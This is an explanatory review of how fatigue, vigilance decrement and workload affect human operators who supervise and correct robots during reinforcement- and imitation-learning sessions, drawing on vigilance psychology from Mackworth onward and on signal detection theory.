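# Operator fatigue, vigilance decrement and workload in long robot supervision sessions

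## What a robot supervisor does during a session

Robot supervision means watching a robot that moves under its own control and taking over when it is about to fail. It is also a way to train robots. An arm that is learning to push a memory card into a circuit board will tilt the card, jam it or miss the slot many times before it becomes reliable. A person who steps in at the right moment saves the attempt and creates a recording of what the arm should have done. A supervision session is a period in which someone watches a robot more or less without a break and may take control of it. It can last well over an hour.

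Someone who watches for rare events tends to respond more slowly and miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Someone who steers a machine for an hour gets tired in a different way. In robot training, the same person does both kinds of work, often in the same session, and whatever that person does or fails to do becomes data. Few researchers have measured the effect directly.

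### One cycle of supervised learning

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described HIL-SERL, a training system that several later projects used as a template or baseline. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the task repeatedly and receives a reward when it succeeds. Before these attempts begin, the operator steers the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else. The researchers use these examples to train a classifier that later decides whether an attempt earns a reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations.

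The cycle then starts. The policy, the learned program that turns camera images and joint positions into movement commands, attempts the task while the operator watches. If the arm drifts toward a position it can't get out of, or keeps trying something that doesn't work, the operator takes control with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller with a knob that moves in three dimensions. The takeover is the moment the operator's commands replace the policy's, and the correction is what the operator does with the arm before handing it back. A single attempt can contain several corrections. After the attempt, the robot puts the parts back with a scripted motion or the operator does it by hand, and the next attempt begins.

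Meanwhile, a second program keeps retraining the policy from two stores of recorded steps. The first store starts with the demonstrations and adds the operator's steps. The second holds the operator's steps and the robot's own. Each training batch takes half its steps from each store, so once training is well under way, a step from the small demonstration store appears much more often than an ordinary step by the robot. Corrections therefore carry extra weight, even clumsy ones, although the policy can move away from a clumsy correction if other actions earn more reward.

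All the tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training except threading a timing belt over two pulleys, which took six. Those times include resets, planned stops and computing, so the operator spent somewhat less time at the controls. Each attempt is brief (the trained arm inserts the memory card in 4.8 seconds), and the operator probably sees hundreds of nearly identical attempts over a 90-minute run.

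The corrections are worth the operator's effort. When Luo and colleagues gave the arm ten times as many demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48 percent of the time with the memory card and never assembled a car dashboard. With corrections, it succeeded every time at both tasks. But part of the operator's skill is knowing when not to intervene. The policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Long corrections that repeatedly led the robot through to success made the learning algorithm overestimate the policy's chance of success, and training became unstable. So even when not correcting the robot, the operator has to decide every few seconds whether to intervene.

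### Who decides when the person steps in

HIL-SERL is human-gated, meaning that the person watches and decides when to take over. In robot-gated supervision, the robot decides when to call the person. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) presents a robot-gated method and tests it on simulated driving and simple grid worlds. The method starts with a set number of human-gated attempts and uses the person's corrections to fit a score for how likely a person would be to step in. The fitting pushes the score toward −1 for actions the person chose and toward +1 for robot actions that differ from the person's choice by more than a set margin. After those attempts, the program scores each action before the robot takes it. If the score passes a threshold, the person gets control and keeps it until the robot's proposed actions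 nearly match the person's own.

With robot-gated methods, nobody has to watch the robot between calls for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), an earlier method of this kind, was also meant to avoid the continuous monitoring that human-gated training requires. But the trigger can make the same two errors as a person: missed corrections, where the robot fails though someone could have prevented it, and unnecessary corrections, where a person takes over though the robot would have succeeded alone. Cai and colleagues show both errors in an older kind of trigger, which calls for help when the policy's outputs look uncertain. In one simulated drive, the car ahead swerved right and the human judged that a takeover was needed, but the uncertainty estimate gave no warning. In another drive, the same estimate triggered a call for help on a curve that the car was handling well.

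Current work tries to make robots' calls for help rarer and more useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an alert policy on past data to call the operator when the robot is stuck and intervention is likely to help. *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a program do most of the intervening, and human intervention came to 0.77 percent across five real manipulation tasks. *ARMADA* (2025) combines automatic failure detection with human control, and two rounds of retraining cut its human intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points. It proposes using the saved effort to have each person supervise more robots. Each operator would then receive more calls, so robot-gated supervision would not necessarily be restful.

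### Time on task, fatigue and workload

People use "tiredness" loosely for several different things in this job. The simplest is time on task, which is how long the operator has been working since the start of the session or the last break. Ninety minutes into an unbroken memory-card run, time on task is 90 minutes, whether the robot has needed constant help or none.

Fatigue is a state of the person. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) reviews research, mostly on driving, and separates three kinds of fatigue by their causes.

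Active fatigue comes from sustained, demanding control work. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 143-minute run of HIL-SERL on an assembly task in which the human controlled 56 percent of the robot's steps. That is at most about 80 minutes of steering, since some of the run may have been spent on resets.

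Passive fatigue comes from monitoring with little to do. At the end of a successful HIL-SERL run, for example, the intervention rate has dropped to zero, but the operator still has to watch the arm repeat the same few-second task. This monotony lowers arousal, and the operator's mind wanders.

Sleep-related fatigue comes from lost sleep, or from working when the body clock favours sleep. An operator who starts a one-hour run at four in the morning already has it. It also interacts with the other two kinds of fatigue, because the body clock influences both, so the same run can be harder at one time of day than at another.

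Workload is the mental and physical effort a task requires, and researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the operator moved a robot arm with a SpaceMouse, shaped its 16-jointed hand with a sensor glove, and switched control on and off with a foot pedal. The workload is presumably high in the first minute, even for someone who isn't tired.

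These distinctions matter in practice because more frequent corrections might well rouse an operator drifting off from boredom, but would be a bad idea for one who has just steered for 80 minutes.

### How the job changes as the robot learns

During a supervision session, the operator tires while the robot learns, and if the training works, the robot needs less help over time. Researchers usually track how much help it needs by intervention coverage, the share of recorded robot steps that the human controlled.

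In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled two-armed robot to put bread on a plate, sweep up litter, and fetch bread from one table to another. A single trained operator supervised every run through a virtual-reality headset, without knowing which learning method was in use. The operator was told to step in when the robot was about to fail but could still recover, for example when the gripper began to open while out of line with the plate. The share of time under human control fell from roughly 15 to 20 percent at the start of training to between 0 and 3 percent near the end. In a 50-second attempt, that is a drop from about eight to ten seconds of human control to at most a second and a half.

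Each of these runs lasted only 25 to 40 minutes, which is short for a study of fatigue. Judging by the comparisons in the paper, though, there were about fifteen runs, which adds up to seven to eight hours of supervision by one person over an unstated number of days. If some ran back to back, the operator was busy, then quiet, then busy again with a new untrained policy, while total time on task kept increasing.

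Coverage is an imperfect stand-in for event rate (how often the robot starts to fail) because it also depends on how long corrections last. In HIL-SERL the operator made long corrections early and short ones later, so coverage could fall faster than the number of takeovers. Yin and colleagues saw something similar in a drawer-pulling task, where the last remaining corrections were brief adjustments of the arm's reach. They describe the operator's job as shifting "from frequent recovery to rare boundary correction".

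This shift does not always happen. Liu and colleagues' HIL-SERL assembly run, the one with 56 percent human control, produced a policy that succeeded one time in ten. HG-DAgger, an older method that trains the policy to copy the corrections, showed no consistent fall in interventions when Luo and colleagues ran it for comparison. An operator on such a run stays busy to the end and is more likely to finish tired than bored.

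When training does go well, failures become rarer as the operator tires, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Suppose the operator is slower to take over in the last half hour than in the first. The operator may be tired, but may also have stopped expecting failures and has reason to trust the robot more. The failures may also have become subtler, since training has already removed the policy's crude mistakes.

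Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, put this into a simple model. The operator adds up the robot's errors over a recent window of *w* steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold α:

Σ c(s, a) > α

c(s, a) is the cost that the operator attaches to taking action *a* in situation *s*. α is high for a distracted operator, but also for an attentive one who trusts the robot to recover by itself. When a human expert supervised simulated robots, the expert sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a slow mistake developing and may have waited to see whether the robot would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. A log of takeover times can't distinguish distraction from a deliberate decision to wait. Comparing the quiet end of the first in a series of back-to-back runs with the quiet end of the fifth would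 help, because the event rate is similar but the time on task is very different.

### Takeover timing and correction quality

The operator's internal state affects the robot through two outcomes. The first is takeover timing, which covers whether the operator takes control at all and how long this takes after the first sign of trouble or an alert (the takeover time). The second is the quality of the correction once the operator has control.

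In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, of which about 40,000 were human corrections. The researchers scored every situation by how promising it was for a well-trained reference policy. Takeovers followed stretches in which this score had stalled or dropped, although the robot's individual actions just before a takeover looked no worse than its other actions. People step in when progress stops, which takes time to notice, so even a fresh operator's takeover time is well above zero. Any slowing from fatigue would add to that baseline.

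The corrections scored below both the reference policy's choices in the same situations and ordinary human demonstrations. Some of the gap to the reference policy may be stylistic, because a person might grasp an object from the left when the policy grasps it from the right, and both work. For the same reason, a low score late in a session would not necessarily be a sign of fatigue.

Missed corrections do the most damage when the learning algorithm treats the absence of a takeover as approval. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues trained a robot to avoid the situations that came just before a takeover and to favour those in which nobody intervened. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) went further and dropped the task reward altogether, giving −1 to the step before a takeover and 0 to every other step. If the arm then lets a part slip and an operator,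 forty minutes into a quiet stretch, doesn't react, every step of the slip gets 0, which is the highest possible reward and the same as for a perfect insertion. A late takeover does similar but smaller harm because it puts the −1 on the wrong step.

HIL-SERL is less exposed to operator inattention. Its classifier checks whether the task succeeded, so a failed attempt that the operator overlooks normally receives no reward, and the main loss is the missed correction. The system of Yin and colleagues falls in between. It learns to predict takeovers from the pedal record, so a missed correction trains it to treat a dangerous situation as safe. However, Yin and colleagues kept that prediction out of the robot's estimate of long-run reward so that one operator's habits would not distort the estimate.

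*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) found that RLIF does well when takeovers are highly informative and degrades as they become less so. RLIF's own simulated experts are somewhat imperfect. One version steps in with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, whenever the robot's action falls short of a reference by more than a set margin. That rule doesn't depend on time on task, but for a person near the end of a long session, the probability would presumably be lower and the margin wider.

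## Laboratory experiments on long periods of watching

Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, these operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more signals as a watch went on.

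### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his first major experiments in 1948. He reduced the radar operator's job to watching a pointer on a plain white surface. Shalev describes the set-up in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. The six-inch pointer moved round in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps. Participants watched for either one hour or two.

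Participants missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Shalev calls the decline drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the remaining hour and a half.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. In another version of the experiment, participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when it rang after an hour with a message telling them to try harder. In a third version, Mackworth warned people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, and this made no difference. So the phone call probably helped because it interrupted the watch, and the encouragement may have added little. In *The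 vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) interpret the results the same way and add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

Later experiments suggest the typical loss is modest and comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. Detections fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of that loss in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. In a 90-minute robot training run, most of the decline would occur in the first half.

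Teichner considered the data poor, however. Few of the studies had measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, so he used each study's best score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the fall that follows. But many studies averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides a rapid early loss. McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023) point out in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* that the decline can start within five minutes under demanding conditions.

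People also react more slowly during long watches. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a Mackworth clock and also pressed a button when a light flashed. Over the session, they reacted more slowly to the light and missed more clock signals. They did best on the clock, and made the fewest false reports, when they were reacting quickly to the light. If the same holds for robot operators, lengthening takeover times and missed corrections probably reflect the same underlying change.

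### Seeing less or responding less

Someone who starts reporting fewer signals may have become worse at distinguishing them from non-signals, or may want more evidence before responding. *Beyond detection rate* points out that most vigilance research relies on measures such as the detection rate, which can't separate these two explanations. Signal detection theory makes it possible to separate them by also using false alarms.

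The theory assumes that everything the observer looks at produces an impression of some strength. Ordinary events give mostly weak impressions and real signals mostly stronger ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The observer responds when an impression passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is zero when the threshold is at the midpoint and positive when the observer is reluctant to respond.

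Suppose an observer starts with a hit rate H of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.10. Sensitivity, d′, is then 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and the response criterion, c, is 0. An hour later, H has dropped to 0.80 and F to 0.05. Now d′ is 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, almost unchanged, but c has risen to 0.40. The observer can tell signals from non-signals about as well as before but is more reluctant to respond.

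In robot supervision, a hit is a takeover when the robot was about to fail, a miss is a needed correction that the operator didn't make, and a false alarm is an unnecessary correction. The operator in the example misses twice as many failures as at the start, but also interrupts the robot half as often when it is doing fine. The second change may even help an algorithm that needs the robot to explore.

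### What makes the decline steeper

The decline depends heavily on the task. One important factor is how many items the observer has to inspect per minute, including both signals and non-signals. Vigilance researchers call this the event rate, but "presentation rate" is a safer name in robot supervision, where "event" could be taken to mean a failure.

When the presentation rate goes up, people detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and decline faster, even if signals make up the same share of what they see. They detect more signals and respond sooner when signals become more frequent. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who train with frequent signals also do better in later tests, even if signals are then rare. This is mildly encouraging for robot supervision, because operators usually start with a robot that fails often.

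Strong signals make performance steadier. In one experiment with sound pulses, a sudden increase in volume halfway through the session raised detections for the rest of it. Detection also improves when signals stay visible for longer, up to about four seconds. Teichner plotted results from an experiment in which a clock hand swept round once a second and occasionally paused. Losses were mostly in the normal range for pauses of 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, but very large for shorter ones. He also found that unusually large losses tended to occur in tasks where the eyes had to follow a moving pointer, jump between positions or adapt to flashing lights, and he attributed the extra loss to tired eyes.

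Memory load is a more disputed factor. In some tasks the display shows everything needed for the judgement, while in others the observer has to compare it with a remembered standard. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman in the late 1970s, people listened for 45 minutes to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only when people judged loudness at the faster rate.

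See and colleagues tested this pattern more widely in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 conditions. They divided the fall in sensitivity from the first period of a session to the last by a measure of random variation over time, and the result averaged 0.71. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the breakdown below, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| What the observer judges | Slow presentation | Fast presentation |
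|---|---|---|
| Physical feature, comparison on display | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols, comparison on display | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Physical feature, comparison from memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols, comparison from memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Parasuraman's combination of memory and speed appears in the third row, but sensitivity also fell in many conditions where his rule predicted no change. See and colleagues concluded that the loss of sensitivity was much more common than people had thought. Several cells are too small to support firm conclusions, and an effect of 0.71 is hard to compare with effect sizes from other fields because the divisor probably leaves out stable differences between people.

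Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, suspected that memory tasks simply take longer. They had 57 students watch pairs of letters for 40 minutes. Only 40 of the 1,200 pairs required a key press. One group had to notice whether the two letters differed in shape or colour, and the other had to remember one combination, a red p with a blue d. The researchers adjusted each student's display time beforehand so that everyone started at a similar level.

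The memory group declined more steeply only when the researchers imposed a deadline and counted later responses as misses. The students could still identify the targets but took longer. Eye tracking showed that the delays grew most in the late stages of each response, such as between finding the second letter and pressing the key. Operators supervising robots also face deadlines, because a slipping part will fall if the operator recognises the slip half a second too late.

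### Sensitivity, bias and lapses

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether sensitivity or bias changes. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decrement to bias, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague, using a clock hand that paused briefly, found a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets had reviewed several dozen studies and found that observers consistently became stricter about reporting a signal over time. Sensitivity usually did not fall significantly, and when it did, the drop was around 20 percent. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues later seemed to show that loss of sensitivity was common after all.

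More recently, Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity comes from how sensitivity is calculated. In many modern tasks, people make almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall any further, so their calculated sensitivity drops.

The error can be large, as in a hypothetical case where an observer's true d′ stays at 4.0 while c rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Hits drop from 93 to 84 percent and false alarms from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. In a block with 100 non-signals, the researcher will most likely count no false alarms at either value of c. Since z(0) is infinite, a common remedy is to enter half a false alarm instead of zero. The calculated d′ then falls from 4.08 to 3.58, although the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

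To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the second group, some named animals without four legs, which people often mistook for targets. When the researchers analysed all the words together, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared the targets only with the similar animals, which drew enough false alarms to measure, bias still shifted but sensitivity did not.

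Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out much of the older literature, and think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss in every kind of vigil. But they accept that a measured loss can be an artefact, and want the work of Parasuraman and See repeated with methods that avoid it. Until then, the 0.71 figure is probably best treated as an overestimate.

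A third possibility is that the observer isn't attending for part of the time. Suppose the observer from the first example, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, stops attending for a tenth of the session and otherwise performs as before. Hits fall to 0.81 and false alarms to 0.09, giving a d′ of 2.22 and a c of 0.23. This looks like a loss of sensitivity combined with more caution, though neither changed while the observer was attending.

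To tell the three apart, researchers need signals of different strengths. McCarley and Yamani (2021) plotted how often people responded at each strength, early and late in a session. A simple version of such a curve is

P(respond) = (1 − λ) Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the strength of the signal and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If sensitivity falls, σ grows and the curve becomes flatter. If the observer becomes more cautious, μ grows and the curve moves toward stronger signals. Lapses raise λ, which lowers the curve's ceiling, so the observer sometimes misses even the most obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found good evidence for all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large study that compared laboratory and online participants, they found evidence for lapses and none for lost sensitivity.

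That study used a 2018 test that mixes several small tasks. In some trials, people have to notice an arrow slightly out of position, and in others they have to stop a running timer as fast as they can. Over a session, people report fewer displaced arrows, make fewer false alarms, and become slower and more erratic with the timer. In an experiment from Feltmate and Klein's own laboratory, a common index of sensitivity to the displaced arrows fell from about 0.905 to 0.886. This drop is very small, and the index falls artificially when bias moves away from neutral.

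So the evidence is stronger for increased caution and lapses than for a loss of sensitivity. Caution and lapses affect robot supervision differently. In the takeover model by Zhu, Meger and Dudek, a cautious operator lets more of the robot's errors accumulate before reacting, while an operator in a lapse doesn't react however large the error becomes. An operator who lets small deviations pass but catches every serious one has probably become more cautious about intervening, whereas one who occasionally misses an obvious collision is probably having lapses.

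### Do the results hold outside the laboratory?

We have good reason to doubt that these laboratory findings apply directly to robot supervision. Participants in vigilance studies are usually beginners. Teichner complained that they typically got a short practice and then one or two sessions, although practice considerably reduces the number of missed signals. He also suspected that motivation drops with each session, partly because he had sat through such experiments himself. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that after several hundred training trials, people could detect some signals almost automatically, and their performance on these did not decline over time. An experienced robot operator might recognise a familiar kind of jam in this way, though probably not a new one.

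Real displays also show more than a single pointer. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although participants missed many signals throughout. But Harry Jerison found that performance with three displays started to fall with the first signal. Nobody seems to have fully reconciled the two results.

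Changing a task to improve measurement can also make it less realistic. Klein and Feltmate quote a speaker at a 1976 symposium who recalled a suggestion to induce more false alarms so that signal detection theory would work. He objected that this might remove the features that made the task a good model of watching. Klein and Feltmate see no perfect compromise and recommend that different researchers accept different weaknesses.

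Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, gave 38 air traffic controllers a standard reaction test before and after real shifts. As a group, the controllers did no worse afterwards. Thirteen trainees who took the test before and after simulator sessions showed no clear change either. But controllers have to stop work to take the test, and Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a break, so some of the controllers may have been less alert at their screens and then recovered before the test. Aich and colleagues treat the field results as preliminary.

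The decline was first seen in real work, which is the best reply to the sceptics. The radar operators were trained, unlike student volunteers, and lives depended on their attention, so it would be odd if the decline existed only in the laboratory. Its size outside the laboratory is less certain, because a figure like Teichner's 10 points applies to simple signals watched by people with little practice.

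### How robot supervision compares

The end of a successful training run, when attempts are repetitive and failures are rare, looks a lot like Mackworth's experiment. It also has some of the features that worsen the vigilance decrement: the operator's eyes follow a moving object, the operator compares each attempt with a memory of how it normally goes, and a late response may be useless.

But most robot failures are much easier to see than the signals in these experiments. McGarry and colleagues showed a gauge for a fifth of a second at a time, and the signal was a needle that had moved by 2.5 degrees. A robot that starts to tilt a part usually gets visibly worse over the next second or two, so an operator who misses the first sign has another chance. Detection should decline less when signals last longer and grow like this, though the operator may still become slower to take over. Operators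 also get short pauses during resets between attempts, and when a part drops, they see at once that they missed a correction. People in a typical vigilance experiment get no such feedback.

In robot training, the operator also affects how often later signals occur, because good corrections make them rarer. Mackworth's pointer skipped at the same rate however well people watched. A robot operator who takes over then steers for several seconds, whereas a laboratory response ends with a key press.

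These differences make it awkward to calculate d′ and c for a robot operator. Teichner noticed a similar problem with the sweeping clock hand, which moves continuously, so any count of non-signals is arbitrary. For a robot, a non-signal could be a whole attempt, a second of movement or a single control step, and the false-alarm rate will differ greatly between them. Counting whole attempts is probably the most sensible choice, but once the operator has taken over, nobody knows whether the robot would have succeeded alone. Researchers can check this in a simulator by restoring the moment before the takeover and letting the robot continue. With a real arm, they would have to put everything back by hand, and the second attempt might still go differently from the first.

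## Theories of why attention declines

How far the laboratory decline carries over to robot supervision depends partly on its cause. If watching uses up a limited mental resource, a tired operator needs rest. If boredom is the cause, the operator needs more to do, and if watching stops seeming worthwhile, better pay might help. Psychologists have defended all three explanations, and a fourth in which people gradually lose control over where their attention goes. Klein and Feltmate observe that these explanations often grew out of ideas that were current when they were proposed.

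### Resource depletion

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that attention declines because monitoring is demanding. They reject the long-held assumption that people monitor screens badly because the task under-stimulates them. In their account, an observer has to judge every event without knowing which one will matter, and this constant work uses up a limited supply of attentional capacity faster than it can recover. With less capacity for each judgement, the observer responds more slowly and misses more signals, and only rest reverses this.

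Resource theorists cite Warm and colleagues' finding that people report becoming less engaged and more distressed during vigilance tasks, especially difficult ones. They also cite experiments that add to the load. In a 2004 experiment described in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026), accuracy fell more steeply over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember something non-spatial. A limited supply of mental resources explains this if watching a display and remembering locations draw on the same part of that supply.

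But nobody has measured the supply of attentional resources. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "qualitative and vague", and depletion can't explain worse performance if worse performance is the only sign of it. Energy is the obvious physical candidate, but Chong and Baldwin point out that the brain's energy use stays nearly constant whether a person is working on a task or resting, and that local blood flow changes by at most 5 percent.

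Helton and Russell (2015) reply to a related criticism by saying that the theory was never about willpower. They argue that a specific kind of processing capacity, closely tied to working memory, runs down. This fits the memory experiments but doesn't explain what physically changes. Chong and Baldwin suggest that connections between neurons strengthen during waking activity and need sleep to reset. This can't fully explain the decline, because Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour, without sleeping. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes another proposal, based on glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the brain's support cells. The brain could draw on it for short bursts when a task seems to justify it.

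### Underload and low arousal

In the late 1990s Tom Manly, Ian Robertson and colleagues argued that when almost every event calls for the same response, responding becomes automatic. Attention then drifts away from the task, so the person gives the routine response even when a rare event calls for a different one. Later versions of the theory add that attention turns inward, to daydreams and plans.

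In their best-known experiment, digits appear on a screen about once a second, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. People often press for the 3 anyway. Gartenberg and colleagues cite research in which monotony, brain injury and everyday absent-mindedness all worsened performance on this kind of task.

Critics say the task isn't much like watching, because participants press a key almost constantly, and some of their errors may come from pressing too fast. Grier and colleagues (2003) raised a different objection after asking people to rate their workload and stress in a standard vigilance task and in a version that Robertson's group had designed to encourage absent-mindedness. People found both demanding and stressful, which is odd if their minds had simply disengaged. Defenders of underload could answer that forcing yourself to attend to something dull is hard and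 unpleasant. We can't tell from a high workload rating whether the person ran out of capacity or was struggling against boredom.

Better support comes from experiments that give people more to do. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites a 2011 experiment by Ariga and Lleras in which people did worse with a less demanding task than with two tasks at once. A more recent experiment found a marked decline at low and high load but none in between, although this result has not always been replicated. If it is right, underload may explain the decline at low load and depletion the decline at high load. Chong and Baldwin discuss a similar way to reconcile the theories, in which underload produces passive fatigue and overload produces active fatigue.

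Arousal theories offer a physical explanation for why underload weakens attention. The locus coeruleus, a small structure in the brainstem, supplies nearly all the norepinephrine in the cortex. The brain responds sharply to task-relevant events when the background activity of this structure is moderate, but irrelevant events compete more easily when it is too low or too high. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment with a simulated automated car in which drivers' pupil size, an indirect measure of this system, decreased during the drive. The drivers' reactions to sounds also tended to slow, and they reported more mind-wandering by the end. Arousal is unlikely to explain every missed signal, because a person can be wide awake and thinking about something else.

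### Opportunity cost

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that attention declines without any mental resource running out. Attention and working memory can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task means giving up other uses. The brain keeps comparing the current task with the alternatives, mostly without the person noticing. When the alternatives look better, the person experiences this as effort, and attention moves elsewhere.

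The standard evidence against depletion theories is that people can recover without resting. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance and pupil responses declined over two hours, then recovered when the experimenters offered a reward. In another study, cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, rewards brought only a brief improvement, which a depletion theorist could explain as the use of a last reserve.

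Esterman and colleagues had themselves found that paying people for accuracy improved their performance overall but did nothing to the decline. That looked like depletion, until they considered how much money was left to win as the task went on. In their new experiments, photographs of cities and mountains faded into each other every 0.8 seconds. Participants pressed a key for cities and held back for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. They started with $18. In one version, each wrong press at a mountain cost 25 cents, so the amount still at stake after *t* minutes of the ten-minute task was roughly

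S(t) = 18(1 − t/10)

In one version, the amount still at stake fell from $18 to $9 at the halfway point and $1.80 after nine minutes. In the other, the whole $18 depended on a single mountain with a green border. It always appeared after ten minutes, but participants didn't know when to expect it, so the full amount was at stake throughout. If attention runs out, performance should decline in both versions. If people are weighing costs and benefits, it should decline much less when the stake stays constant.

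With the small losses, sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.08 a minute. With the large loss still pending, it fell by only 0.01 a minute among people who had already done the small-loss version. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because people who did the small-loss version second still declined. But when the large-loss version came first, one group declined by 0.105 a minute despite the $18, while another showed no significant decline. Each group had only 18 people, and ten minutes is short compared with a robot training session.

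Critics often worry that this theory can fit any result, since a researcher can always suppose that the alternatives became more attractive. Esterman and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing the stakes in advance. They still need an extra assumption to explain the group that declined anyway, and suggest that people must experience a task before they can judge its costs and benefits. They also accept that an unfamiliar task might deplete some resource.

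Peter Hancock argues, more radically, that the decrement exists because researchers impose an artificial watch on people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* disputes this because attention also declines in automated driving and military monitoring. An operator who has to watch a robot for 90 minutes is in much the same position as Hancock's participants, so his argument gives little reason to expect operators to avoid the decline.

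### Resource control

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, tried to combine the workload and mind-wandering evidence. They assume that a person's total capacity stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. In their account, keeping attention on the task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking toward a goal. As control weakens over time, more of the person's capacity goes to unrelated thoughts.

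Suppose an operator has 100 units of attention, and mind-wandering takes up 20 of them at the start and 40 an hour later. Watching one robot needs 50 units, so the remaining 60 are still enough. A job that needs 80 goes well at first but badly after an hour. Harder tasks can therefore show a steeper decline even though people's minds wander more during easy ones. But the result would be the same if there were no mind-wandering and total attention shrank from 80 units to 60, so we can't use a steeper decline in hard tasks to determine whether total attention shrank or mind-wandering took up more of it.

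*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* uses data from 617 people who took the 2018 test with the displaced arrows and the running timer. In the test's main task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it, which may point the other way. During the session, people got worse at handling this conflict and at detecting rare signals. This fits the theory, although the two declines may have a common cause.

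The theory also has to explain why control weakens if nothing is being depleted. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret the theory to mean that control itself becomes depleted, which would make it another depletion theory. Thomson, Besner and Smilek instead suggest that people learn how rare the signals are and settle into a less effortful way of watching. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls this explanation rather abstract. Gartenberg and colleagues propose a more concrete model, in which goal-directed thinking stops for tens of milliseconds at a time. A few such interruptions slow a response, and many can make the person miss a deadline.

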